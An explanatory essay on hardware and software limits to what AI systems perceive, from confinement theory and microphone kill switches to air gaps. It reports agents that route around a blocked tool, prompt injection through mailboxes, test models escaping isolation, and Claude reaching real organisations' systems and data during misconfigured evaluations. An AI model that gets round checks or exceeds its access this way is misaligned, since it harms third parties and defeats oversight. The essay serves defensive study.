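# Hardware and Software Limits on What an AI System Can Perceive

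## What it means to limit what an AI system can perceive

An AI system perceives only what reaches it through its inputs. A chatbot receives text, a home robot receives a camera feed, and an AI agent (a language model that runs software tools in a loop to reach a goal) also receives files, web pages and the results of its own commands. Engineers can restrict these inputs by disconnecting a sensor, keeping a machine off every network, processing data inside protected hardware, denying a program permission, or training the model to decline. Households want such restrictions for privacy and companies want them for confidentiality, while researchers who test AI systems often need to control what information a system has during the test. The methods differ a good deal in how much must work correctly for them to be reliable.

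A *channel* is any path by which information reaches an AI system, such as a sensor, a file, a network link or a prompt. A *perception limit* restricts which channels the system has or what they carry.

### Receiving, using and passing on

A household assistant might have a camera and a microphone in the kitchen, and access to its owner's mailbox and the web. The owner is about to talk with her sister about a medical diagnosis and does not want the assistant to hear. Afterwards, it should answer mail and look things up as before.

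People easily confuse her wish with at least two others. She might accept an assistant that receives the conversation but never acts on it by, say, recommending clinics. Or she might care only that it tells nobody. Only keeping the conversation from reaching the assistant is a perception limit, because an assistant that records every word and keeps it secret has still perceived the conversation.

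*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how information moves through one family of open-source assistants. When an event such as a message or a scheduled alarm arrives, the runtime, the ordinary program around the model, combines the request with the chat history, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools in a list of messages. The model takes in the list and produces a next step. If that step is a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the list and runs the model again. This repeats until the task ends and the user receives a reply.

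On this account, the model has received everything in the list. Much of the list never appears in the reply, and Pirch and colleagues note that intermediate messages can contain sensitive data even when nobody intended to show them to the user. The assistant's answers are therefore poor evidence of what it has received.

Stored memory is also an input channel, but a delayed one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three widely used coding agents and found that text an agent wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. Deleting the file did not remove the text, because the session transcript held a copy. If another program in the house saves a transcript of the sisters' conversation where the assistant keeps its notes, having the microphone off all evening will not have kept the conversation from the assistant.

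Channels also differ in who starts the transfer. Some deliver input whether or not the model does anything, as when the runtime feeds it live audio. Others deliver input only when the model requests it, as when the model opens an e-mail. A model can therefore keep an e-mail's contents out of its input by not opening it, but it cannot decline audio that the runtime feeds it.

Monitoring also differs from limiting. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a test environment for AI systems as a set of components, with separate items for the boundary, the monitors that record events and the risk that remains. The owner can learn that her limit failed from a log showing that the microphone was live at half past seven, but the log did not block the sound.

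### Lampson's confinement problem

The literature on keeping a program from passing on the data it receives takes much of its vocabulary from a three-page paper, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The paper considers a program, the *customer*, that calls another program, the *service*, which somebody else wrote and which may be untrustworthy. The customer has to give the service some data to get the job done. Lampson assumes that the customer can already stop the service from reading anything else, but the service may still leak the customer's data, which means transmitting it to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, which the customer can keep as evidence, a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is to constrain an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak, even if the constraint stops the program from working.

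Lampson sorts possible leaks into three kinds by the path they use. The first is storage that the service can write and an outside program can read. The second is legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, since the service's owner has to receive a copy and could find data encoded in it. The third is *covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the service's effect on how busy the computer is. Noise on a covert channel does not protect the customer, because a suitable code can get the data through any nonzero effect, though the rate may be very low.

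Total isolation is sufficient to confine a program. Under this rule, the program keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program. Lampson thought this impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. His replacement rule, *transitivity*, requires that any program a confined program calls be either trusted or confined as well. Bills and system load can also leak information, so Lampson proposed that the customer determine what goes into these channels and the operating system enforce it, slowing the program down if necessary. Where enforcement takes too many resources, a customer may settle for a cap on the rate of leakage. All these measures require a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every one in a system of even moderate complexity.

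A perception limit runs in the opposite direction, since the data starts outside and should stay there. It still requires a complete list of channels. Transitivity also applies in reverse, so if the assistant can query the sister's phone or the doorbell camera, each device must either lack the conversation or be trusted not to pass it on. Lampson's analysis also gives the owner a reason to prefer keeping information out where she can, because an assistant that never received the conversation can't leak it through any channel, covert or otherwise.

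### Where the five limits act

Sound in the kitchen passes through a microphone, a converter chip, the operating system and the assistant's runtime before it reaches the model. The limits act at different points on that route, except for an air gap, which isolates the system from outside networks and leaves the route intact.

| Limit | Where it acts | What the model has received if the limit works |
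|---|---|---|
| Sensor cutoff | At the microphone or its wiring | No sound from the kitchen |
| Air gap (no network connection to the outside) | At the machine's network links | Nothing from the live web or the mailbox, but all of the sound |
| Trusted execution environment, or TEE (a processor-protected area that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or alter) | Around the memory where a program handles the data | Only what the protected program releases, for instance a timer request without the recording |
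| Software permission | In the operating system, between the device and the assistant | No sound, though the machine itself may still have it |
| Refusal | In the model | The whole conversation, unless the model had to request it |

One limit cannot replace another. Disabling the microphone does not stop the assistant from reading the e-mail that the sister sends the next morning with the specialist's name. An air-gapped assistant with a working microphone receives the entire conversation but cannot send it over a network, so for this owner the air gap is closer to confinement than to a perception limit.

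### The reference monitor

The usual test of a mechanism that controls access comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The central threat in the study was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. As a defence, the study proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a subject (a user or a program) to reach an object (a file, a program, a device) against a list of what that subject may do. One can draw the list as a grid, with subjects down the side, objects along the top and permitted operations in the cells. The cell for the assistant and the microphone should be empty for the length of the conversation.

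Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be tamperproof, because a check that its subjects can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

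A Honeywell computer of the day met none of the requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism made the mechanism far too large to verify, since the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Several teams had already broken into it. Anderson also gave little weight to failed break-in tests, because the security of a system is still unknown when a team finds no flaw.

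The concept depends on many assumptions, including reliable identification of users, physical security and working hardware. Even a perfect monitor on the assistant's microphone would not control what a visitor's phone on the table picks up.

Li and colleagues applied the same requirements to present-day defences for AI agents. Rules in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any request, met none of them, because the model may not follow the rules, other text in the same input can override them, and nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond. Sandboxes that confine the whole agent from outside met all three. Li and colleagues reached these judgments by reasoning about the designs. Their experiments showed that a check outside the model covers only the requests that pass through it. In the agents they tested, file checks were inside individual tools,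 so when one tool refused access to a file, another could still allow it.

### The trusted computing base

A guarantee's *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that a part's failure can break the guarantee. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. A later paper by Lampson, *Computer Security in the Real World*, also includes passwords, access lists, permissions and the rest of the system's configuration.

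What the trusted computing base contains depends on the policy. In one of Lampson's examples, machines on an office network may reach the web and no other internet service. The trusted computing base is then just the firewall, assuming no other connection exists. If the policy also forbids running downloaded software, the base includes the browser code and its settings too. For the kitchen conversation, a switch that breaks the microphone's wire requires trust in the switch, the wiring and the absence of a second microphone. A permission setting requires trust in the operating system and everyone who can change the setting. Relying on the model to refuse requires trust in the model as well.

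*Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring AI agents, explicitly treats the agent's model, tools, memory and processes as one untrusted unit. It trusts the monitor, the host machine and the isolation layer around that unit. It also assumes that the monitored channels are the unit's only connections to the outside, and that the company serving the model does not collude with an attacker. The design controls outgoing effects, but the assumption about the company matters just as much for incoming information. If the household assistant's model runs on a company's servers, any audio that reaches the model has also reached the company's machines.

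Another condition is easy to overlook. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) writes Req(*a*) for the protected effects that a monitor has verified for an action *a*, and Eff(*S*, *a*) for the effects that the action really has when the system is in state *S*. The monitor's approval is sound only if

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*),

that is, if the action does nothing beyond what the monitor checked. An updated tool can break this condition while keeping its old name. The paper's examples are changes to files, but reading seems open to the same failure. Suppose a calendar tool begins to return the e-mails attached to each appointment. The monitor still registers a request for the calendar, and the sister's message arrives with it.

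Setup is probably the weakest part in practice. Lampson expects it to usually be wrong, because less skilled people do it and every installation differs. People complain when too little access stops them working, but too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an obvious attack. For example, an owner may never find out that her microphone block does nothing, whereas she will notice a block that is too thorough the next time she asks for a timer.

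### Between hardware and software

A limit is *hardware-enforced* if circuits or physical separation enforce it and no software on the device can change them. It is *software-enforced* if it depends on code, which someone could reconfigure and which could contain a flaw. These are the ends of a scale, and a limit can rely on both hardware and software. In 1972, the second volume of Anderson's study defined the checking mechanism as a combination of the two, and recommended hardware checks for general-purpose machines largely because they were efficient.

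Many parts of a modern device fall between fixed hardware and easily changed software. Firmware is software stored in a component such as a microphone controller. The main operating system may be unable to change it, but the manufacturer can often replace it with an update. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart, usually with help from the processor, and it sits beneath the operating systems it controls. Two buttons labeled "mute" may work differently, since a mute button might break a wire, signal firmware or change a setting. The protection a button gives depends mainly on what could reverse its effect, and on whether the assistant, or anyone directing the assistant, has access to that mechanism.

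### Three assumptions about the system

How strong a limit must be depends on what one assumes about the system it restricts. Lampson's list of threats includes programs that are "buggy or hostile" and gullible programs that take bad instructions from others. Applied to AI systems, this list gives three assumptions.

A *careless* system makes no particular effort to respect its limits, though it isn't trying to get past them. The household assistant might switch the microphone back on to handle a timer request. A capable system can be quite persistent in this way without being hostile, simply because it has a task to finish. In one test by Li and colleagues, an agent used a second tool to write a file outside its working folder in all five runs, in four of them after the first tool had blocked the write.

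A *misled* system acts for a third party without recognising it. This happens mainly through *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The assistant's mailbox is an obvious place to hide them. All four agents in the case study by Pirch and colleagues put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context and relied on the model alone to tell them apart.

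An *adversarial* system tries to get past its limits. Operating system designers have long assumed that a running program may be hostile, whereas Li and colleagues observe that developers of agent software mostly treat the model as a cooperative component. Developers can design for an adversarial system without believing that any particular model is hostile. Anderson's panel chose the term "malicious user" partly to avoid arguments about motive, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee called for the same defence.

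## Switches that disconnect cameras and microphones

The most direct way to keep a kitchen conversation from the assistant is to stop the microphone from delivering a signal. No sound from that microphone then reaches the assistant, even if the assistant is careless, misled or hostile. Several products have a control that is supposed to do this, but not all of these controls break a circuit.

### Apple's microphone disconnect

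Apple has published a fairly detailed account of one hardware cutoff. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* covers Mac laptops with either Apple's own processors or its T2 security chip, in which closing the lid disables the microphone. It works as follows:

1. One or more sensors detect that the lid has closed. A sensor might respond to a magnet or measure the angle of the hinge.
2. The sensor sends a signal directly to a small block of logic that nobody can reprogram.
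3. The logic steadies the signal. It ignores brief flickers, and it can use different thresholds for opening and closing so that a lid resting near the threshold does not switch the microphone on and off. It may wait up to 500 milliseconds before acting.
4. The logic disables a line. In some products this is the line that carries data from the microphone to the main chip. In others it is an input that the microphone needs in order to run, such as the clock line, whose regular pulses time its samples.

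Because no step depends on the operating system, Apple intends the cutoff to work even against software with root or kernel privileges, the highest levels of control over macOS, and against firmware, including the T2 chip's own. A program can still request audio but won't get any. Some lid sensors need calibration, so Apple sets the values in the factory and permanently locks the sensitive ones to prevent software from weakening the cutoff by changing them later.

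This design does well on Anderson's three requirements for an access check. All the microphone's sound depends on the line, software cannot alter the logic, and the logic is small enough for a person to analyse completely. But it only works with the lid closed. When the lid is open, the operating system controls access to the sound.

The disconnect also varies by model. Apple says it uses hardware alone on 13-inch laptops with the T2 chip, all T2 laptops from 2019 or later, and all laptops with Apple processors, which suggests that a few older machines also rely on something else. iPads from 2020 onwards have the same disconnect, but it works only when a compatible case is closed.

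Apple does not electrically disconnect the camera, because the closed laptop lid completely blocks its view. The microphone needs an electrical cutoff because sound can pass through the lid.

### Switches, shutters and mute buttons

Nobody can use Apple's cutoff while working on the laptop, but Purism, which sells privacy-focused computers and phones, fits switches that the user operates by hand. Purism's *Hardware Kill Switches* describes them as physically severing the circuit. Once the circuit is open, software cannot close it. The Librem 14 and Librem 15 laptops have one switch for wireless and Bluetooth and another for the camera and microphone. The Librem 5 phone adds a third for the cellular modem. Because the camera and microphone share a switch, a user cannot use it to turn off only her camera during a call.

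A lens shutter is simpler. The camera may keep running, but it records only the back of the shutter, and anyone nearby can check whether it is closed. Apple's *Don't close your MacBook, MacBook Air or MacBook Pro with a cover* advises against closing a laptop with the camera covered and warns that covers may interfere with the sensor that adjusts screen brightness. It recommends using the green indicator light and the settings for which apps may use the camera instead. There may be good reasons to protect the screen, but a light and a software setting protect privacy less than a piece of plastic over the lens.

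Microphones have no good equivalent of the shutter that covers a camera. *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) notes that some people cover their smart speakers with a towel or keep away from them. Sound travels through many materials, so these people can't tell how much the speaker still picks up.

Most smart speakers have a mute button. On Google's speakers it is a switch on the back, which often shows orange or red when the microphone is off. When the microphone is on, the speaker processes short snippets of sound to detect the phrase "Hey Google". Once activated, it sends the request to Google's servers. A similar-sounding noise can activate it by mistake. According to Google, muting the microphone pauses the processing of snippets. Google does not specify on its help page whether the switch breaks a circuit or signals software to stop, and an owner can't tell which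 from the outside.

### Kill switches that are commands

The term "kill switch" can also refer to software. Ghaf, a platform that divides a computer into virtual machines, has a typed kill switch command that can remove the internal microphone, camera, network or Bluetooth device from the virtual machine that uses it. A second command puts the device back.

This limit is still useful because programs in that virtual machine lose the device altogether, which is better than relying on a setting in each program. An assistant could not reverse it without rights over the underlying system, which an assistant that administers the whole computer would have. The Ghaf command does not cover external USB cameras and microphones, so a USB headset would remain available. According to the documentation, some computers also have a physical camera switch that overrides the software control.

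To tell the kinds of switch apart, a buyer can ask whether an app, a voice command or an update could turn the sensor back on, and check which software the maker says cannot do so. Apple explicitly includes firmware and software with root or kernel privileges, while a claim that a button "mutes the microphone" leaves open whether software can unmute it. A circuit diagram or an independent teardown is better evidence than the maker's statements, since a specialist can compare it with the device.

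Checking from inside the operating system is much less informative. According to Ghaf's documentation, users should confirm a block by checking which devices the virtual machine still lists. A missing entry shows that the device is gone for now, but not whether a broken wire or a command removed it.

| Control | How it works | What restores the sensor | What the owner can check |
|---|---|---|---|
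| Apple's lid disconnect | Fixed logic disables a microphone line | Opening the lid | Very little, apart from Apple's description |
| Purism's switch | Breaks the circuit to the camera and microphone | Moving the switch by hand | The switch's position, and the circuit with the case open |
| Lens shutter | Blocks the light | Moving the shutter by hand | Everything, by looking |
| Mute button on a speaker | Depends on the product | A hand, and possibly software | Usually only a colour or a light |
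| Ghaf's command | Software removes the device from a virtual machine | Another command | The device list, which is itself software |

### Indicator lights

An indicator light shows that a sensor is on but does not prevent sensing. It may still help, because a person who sees the light can leave or object. This works only if the light comes on whenever the sensor does, and if someone notices it and knows what it means.

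Brocker and Checkoway (2014) showed in *iSeeYou* that an ordinary program without administrator rights could capture video with the camera light off on some older MacBook laptops and iMac desktops. Apple had designed the built-in camera in these computers with an electrical link between the image sensor and the light, which AppleInsider's *Researchers find way to activate iSight cameras without alerting users* calls a "hardware interlock". But the light also depended on the camera's firmware, which software on the computer could replace. The same weakness allowed malware in a virtual machine to reach the host computer.

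Brocker and Checkoway also wrote a defence that stops ordinary programs from changing the camera's firmware. It helps, but the light's reliability then depends on the operating system's kernel. The finding covers Mac models up to roughly 2008, according to Graham Cluley's *Webcam spying without turning on the LED?*, so it is not evidence that current Macs have the flaw.

Apple's MacBook Neo, a 2026 laptop, uses a green dot on its screen instead of a separate camera light. Software normally controls what a screen displays, but Apple designed this indicator so that untrusted software, even with root or kernel privileges, cannot use the camera without lighting the dot. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* describes a combination of system software and dedicated parts of the processor. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera* (2026)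 withdraws an earlier presumption that dedicated lights are significantly more secure than dots on a screen.

That seems right, since the older MacBooks had a dedicated light and it failed. But Apple makes a weaker claim about the dot than about the microphone disconnect. The dot relies partly on system software, and Apple's description does not rule out interference by firmware.

### Recording lights on smart glasses

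On smart glasses, the light is mainly for other people, who have no control over the camera. Meta's glasses have had one since the first model in 2021. When Meta launched the Ray-Ban Meta line in 2023, it enlarged the light from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, added a blinking pattern and made the glasses disable capture if something covers the light.

The light turns on when the wearer saves or streams photos or videos, which Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) calls "active capture". It stays off when the wearer uses AI features, such as asking the assistant to translate a menu. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI interaction, and that bystanders care most about images the wearer might share. For AI features, Meta relies on other measures, such as removing key identifying information.

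The first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses is an exception, since its light turns on for all camera use because of how the device is built. The retailer Sunglass Hut also tells customers that the light stays on during a "live AI" session, in which the assistant listens continuously.

Meta's argument about habituation is reasonable, but acting on it makes the light a poor guide to what an AI system perceives. A bystander who sees no light can conclude, at most, that the wearer isn't saving a picture, because the camera may still be sending images to a model.

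Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* that a light on Google's glasses comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery. When the wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI model, about the scene, the glasses are meant to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. If this works, it limits what the model can perceive, because the faces never reach it. Pogorelec describes the redaction and the glasses' tamper detection as design intentions and advises testing both before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

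Both companies also make recording depend on the light, so the light is part of a cutoff. In July 2026, Meta (2026) announced an update that disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light. The following month, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Meta was using an update to close a gap in the existing check for a covered light. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reported that an independent test found that the fix works. Since Meta could repair the check with an update, at least part of it must be in software. That made the repair quick, but an update could also weaken the check.

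German authorities disagree about whether people can see the light well enough. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Network Agency saw no basis for banning the glasses because the light makes recording recognisable. *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a first-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which already had the larger light, and found the light perceptible only to a limited extent, especially outdoors and in direct sunlight. The authority therefore considers the glasses permissible only in exceptional cases.

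The German dispute is mostly about recordings that do turn the light on. *Meta's AI Modes Record Without the LED. Should Germany's Regulator Reconsider?* (Knake, 2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency had no assessment to share when Knake asked about AI modes that leave it off. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Meta is testing prototype glasses that collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer can later ask the AI what happened. Executives have discussed leaving the light off for these features too, though the plans could change.

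### Whether people trust physical controls

Brocker and Checkoway's result suggests that people are right to doubt a camera's indicator light. In *Tangible Privacy*, Ahmad, Farzan and colleagues (2020) interviewed 19 people about a Nest Cam security camera and an Echo Show voice assistant. Much like guests in someone else's home, none had owned either device or knew how it worked. They were unsure whether the devices were recording, so they wanted or used physical workarounds.

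The researchers developed the idea of *tangible privacy* from these interviews. It requires controls and feedback that people can handle or feel, and that leave no doubt about whether the sensor is working. A lens cap or a sticker over a laptop camera meets this requirement, but an indicator light does not, because a bystander may worry that the camera is recording while the light is off.

Two years later, much of the same team tested the idea in an online experiment with 261 people. In *Tangible Privacy for Smart Voice Assistants*, Ahmad, Akter and colleagues (2022) asked participants to imagine a private conversation with a friend in a hotel room that had a voice assistant. Each participant saw one of six designs. The microphone's control was either a physical switch or an app, and the feedback came from a light, an app or the microphone's plug, which people could watch disconnect under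 a transparent cover. Participants rated devices with built-in physical controls as more trustworthy and usable than devices without them.

Do and colleagues interviewed 10 people who avoided smart speakers because of privacy concerns. These people wanted to see for themselves that a microphone was off, and distrusted mute buttons because an attacker or the manufacturer might manipulate the software behind them. The researchers then built Candid Mic, a working microphone that has no battery and runs on ambient light. Opening its case exposes the light-harvesting cells, and closing it physically separates them from the microphone, which cuts its power.

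Sixteen people with privacy concerns then used both Candid Mic and the mute button of an Amazon Echo Dot, in varying order. They trusted Candid Mic significantly more to be off when they wanted it off. In interviews afterwards, they said this was because they could see the break in the power line. Do and colleagues conclude that a hardware switch hidden inside a device will not give users this assurance. By that standard, Apple's disconnect offers strong protection, but users cannot confirm that it is working.

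These studies measured trust rather than protection. Participants in the 2022 experiment judged virtual prototypes, so I expect a convincing slide switch that only signalled the firmware would score about as well as one that cut a wire. Everyone in the Candid Mic test already worried about smart speakers, so the result may not apply to people who don't.

It is also unclear whether people would use a control they trust. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018) found that smart speaker users rarely pressed the mute button and considered the privacy controls cumbersome. Ahmad and colleagues cite another study in which people preferred a phone app to physical controls for privacy devices on their speakers. That preference doesn't fit easily with Ahmad and colleagues' own usability result.

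### Where a switch falls short

A switch that disconnects the microphone is simple because it blocks all sound, so the assistant misses a request for a timer as well as a conversation about a diagnosis. If the owner wants the assistant to receive only requests addressed to it, software has to process the sound in order to sort it. Google's face redaction similarly needs access to the faces it removes. Even when one sensor is disconnected, others may still reveal some of what it would have captured.

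Someone also has to operate the switch at the right moment, and an owner may forget to turn the microphone off before a visitor arrives. Apple's lid switch reduces this risk because people close the lid anyway. Candid Mic goes further by staying off until someone opens it. Neither design helps a visitor who doesn't know the device is there.

The need to trust the maker is harder to remove. Do and colleagues note that an iPhone's microphone indicator is relatively credible for other companies' apps, because Apple's interests are separate from theirs. With a smart speaker, the company that makes the mute button may also profit from the recordings. TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide* argues that Apple could not lie about its security for long, given how many researchers and attackers examine its products. This argument has some merit, but scrutiny can be slow. The Johns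 Hopkins findings became public about five years after the last affected models. A visible break in a circuit requires less trust, although the buyer still has to believe that there isn't a second microphone.

A cutoff also doesn't delete sound that the device has already captured. Google may save a user's interactions with its assistant in her account, where she can delete them or set them to delete automatically. The digital-rights group EFF reports that audio from conversations with Meta's AI on its glasses is saved by default until the user deletes it by hand. In one survey that Ahmad and colleagues cite, almost half of the respondents didn't know that their voice recordings were in the cloud, and even fewer had ever deleted any. If the sisters first discussed the diagnosis last week with the microphone on, the owner has to find and delete that recording too, along with any notes the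 assistant made from it.

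## Air gaps and offline copies of the web

A network link opens thousands of channels to websites, mailboxes and online services, compared with the single channel that a microphone switch controls. Nobody could list them all and block them one at a time, so cutting the link is simpler. Doing so matters more to researchers who train or test a model than to the owner of a device in the kitchen, because it keeps the live web out of the model's input and prevents the model from acting on the live web.

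The hard part of air-gapping a system is confirming that it has no connection to the internet. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that models had reached the internet from environments that should have had no connection to it. By the end of October, both had restricted live internet access much further.

### Separation, one-way links and blocked traffic

Strictly, an air-gapped machine has no outside connection. People also use the term loosely for a machine with a one-way connection, or for one with an ordinary connection that a firewall blocks. These three arrangements fail in different ways.

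*Full physical separation* means that no cable connects the machine to an outside network and that the machine has no working radio. A laptop without wireless hardware qualifies as long as nobody plugs in a network cable or wireless adapter, but turning Wi-Fi off in the settings is not enough, because software can turn it back on. The trusted computing base then consists mostly of the rooms and the people who control the doors, the cabling and the incoming equipment. An inspector can check the separation by tracing cables and opening cases. In a data centre with thousands of machines, this would take a long time, and someone would have to repeat it whenever the equipment changed.

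A *data diode* is a link that can carry data in only one direction. A common design uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving side has nothing to send light with, so no software there can send anything back. Ordinary network protocols rely on replies, with the receiver confirming what has arrived and the sender repeating what got lost. Programs on each side of the diode therefore have to imitate the missing replies, and the sender usually adds redundant data so that the receiver can repair gaps. If those programs fail, data goes missing, but the link still can't carry data backwards, so the programs are outside the trusted computing base for the one-way guarantee.

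A data diode passes data in only one direction, and that direction determines what it protects. A power station can use one to send readings to the company's offices while blocking anything coming back, which limits what the control system can perceive. A military network can use one to take documents in without letting secrets out. This is confinement in Lampson's sense, and whoever chooses the documents determines what the network can perceive. For an AI system in a test, an outward diode could carry logs to the people watching, and an inward one could deliver data. Installing both recreates a two-way link. Neither one alone allows browsing, because a machine has to send a request and receive the answer to read a web page.

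The weakest arrangement is *a network configured to block traffic*. The cables are in place, but a firewall or similar software drops any traffic its rules don't allow. AI developers rely on this heavily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists, as part of the company's security work, blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also recommends that cybersecurity test environments, by default, have no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's own API, which other programs use to send text to the model and get text back.

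That exception exists because an agent's commands usually run in the test environment, while the model runs on other servers. Even the strict default therefore includes an open connection that carries text in both directions at every step. Most blocked networks need some exceptions like this. Each one is a channel, and somebody with the right permissions can add another in minutes without any visible change to the machine.

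| Arrangement | What enforces it | What could undo it | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full physical separation | The absence of cables and radios | A person who connects something | Tracing cables and opening cases |
| Data diode | Hardware that can only send or only receive | A second link, or a diode installed the wrong way round | Inspecting the device and looking for other links |
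| Blocked traffic | Firewall rules and the software that applies them | A changed, missing or mistaken rule, or a flaw in the software | Reading the rules and testing the connection, each time |

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that several security specialists concluded that blocking traffic was no longer enough for some tests. These specialists said that models with the strongest hacking abilities may need a fully cordoned-off environment, since OpenAI's agents had got past the standard restrictions. That is a reasonable inference about models that can find new flaws in software, but it is a less complete answer to what happened at Anthropic, where no model had to break anything.

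### What still crosses an air gap

A completely isolated machine is not much use, so operators of separated networks have to move some things across by hand. Software needs updates, and files arrive on USB drives and discs. Equipment makers may ask for a temporary remote connection to diagnose faults, which somebody then has to remember to remove. The people who use the machines also carry information in and out.

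Stuxnet is the usual historical example of malicious software crossing an air gap. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, and somebody carried it in, knowingly or not. An air gap removes only the network link, so the plant's security also depended on everything its staff and contractors brought inside.

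The largest thing carried across an AI system's air gap is the model itself. Its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, hold much of what it learned from its training data. Disconnecting the machine removes none of this, so an air gap limits only what the system can learn afterwards. A model trained on last spring's web, for example, can still draw on much of that content offline.

Prompts are the other large channel. A tester who pastes a news article into a question carries it across the gap, just as someone with a USB drive would. If the owner's household assistant ran on a separated machine, it would not receive her sister's e-mail until a relative copied the week's mail over for it to sort. Operators of separated networks commonly reduce this risk by sending all incoming files through one checkpoint, where staff scan and record them. The record is useful mainly because it gives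 an outsider a list of what has crossed, but it will not include what someone read elsewhere and typed in from memory.

### Anthropic's July 2026 incidents

Anthropic uses *capture-the-flag* challenges to measure how well its models can hack. The model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Some of these challenges ran in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests. In the prompts, Anthropic told its model Claude that the environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access.

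Internet access was in fact open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines misconfigured without either company knowing. In three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, mostly while treating them as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

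Nobody was looking for such incidents until OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts, the step-by-step records of test runs, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It found the three incidents the next day and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the organisations before it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

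The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the three incidents involved six of them. Four of the six were attempts at the same challenge, in which the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All ran without the monitoring and blocking that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the underlying models could do. Anthropic points out that testing this way is safe only if the environment keeps the model contained.

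The July review missed an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search, which Anthropic reported in September and which brought the total to four. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. A misconfiguration had again connected a model to the internet, and the model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had reached other organisations' systems. The same kind of mistake had therefore been giving models internet access for about half a year before anyone noticed.

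The isolation may have failed in more than 6 of the 141,006 runs. If Claude solved the challenge without trying the internet, the transcript would look the same whether the connection was open or closed.

The companies and the model shared the same false belief. Claude got its belief from Anthropic's prompt, so it could not serve as an independent check on Anthropic's belief. What Claude encountered did not settle the matter either, because people who build these tests include realistic details on purpose. Anthropic accepts that a realistic target would not by itself show a model that it had left the simulation. Nobody complained about the excess access, as Lampson's warning about setup would predict.

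### Checking the isolation itself

Anthropic's July account said the company could have caught the fault by validating every path to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Its August account said the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

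The company had been working hard on security since April, but it concedes that this work missed evaluations, above all those that outside partners ran. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. For most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a sample is a poor way to find a rare event. Suppose that reviewers check a random fraction *f* of all runs, and that six runs contain an incident. The chance that at least one of the six is in the sample is

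1 − (1 − *f*)⁶,

which comes to about 6% if they check one run in a hundred and about 47% if they check one in ten. Even then the reviewers must recognise what they have found. A test of the connection could have found the fault before the first run, whatever the model went on to do.

Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. A single check would not be enough when isolation depends on network settings, because someone may add an exception a few days later. Before a series of runs, partners should also have the model itself look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This is sensible, though Anderson's reservation about failed break-in tests still applies, and a hostile model would have a reason not to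 report what it found.

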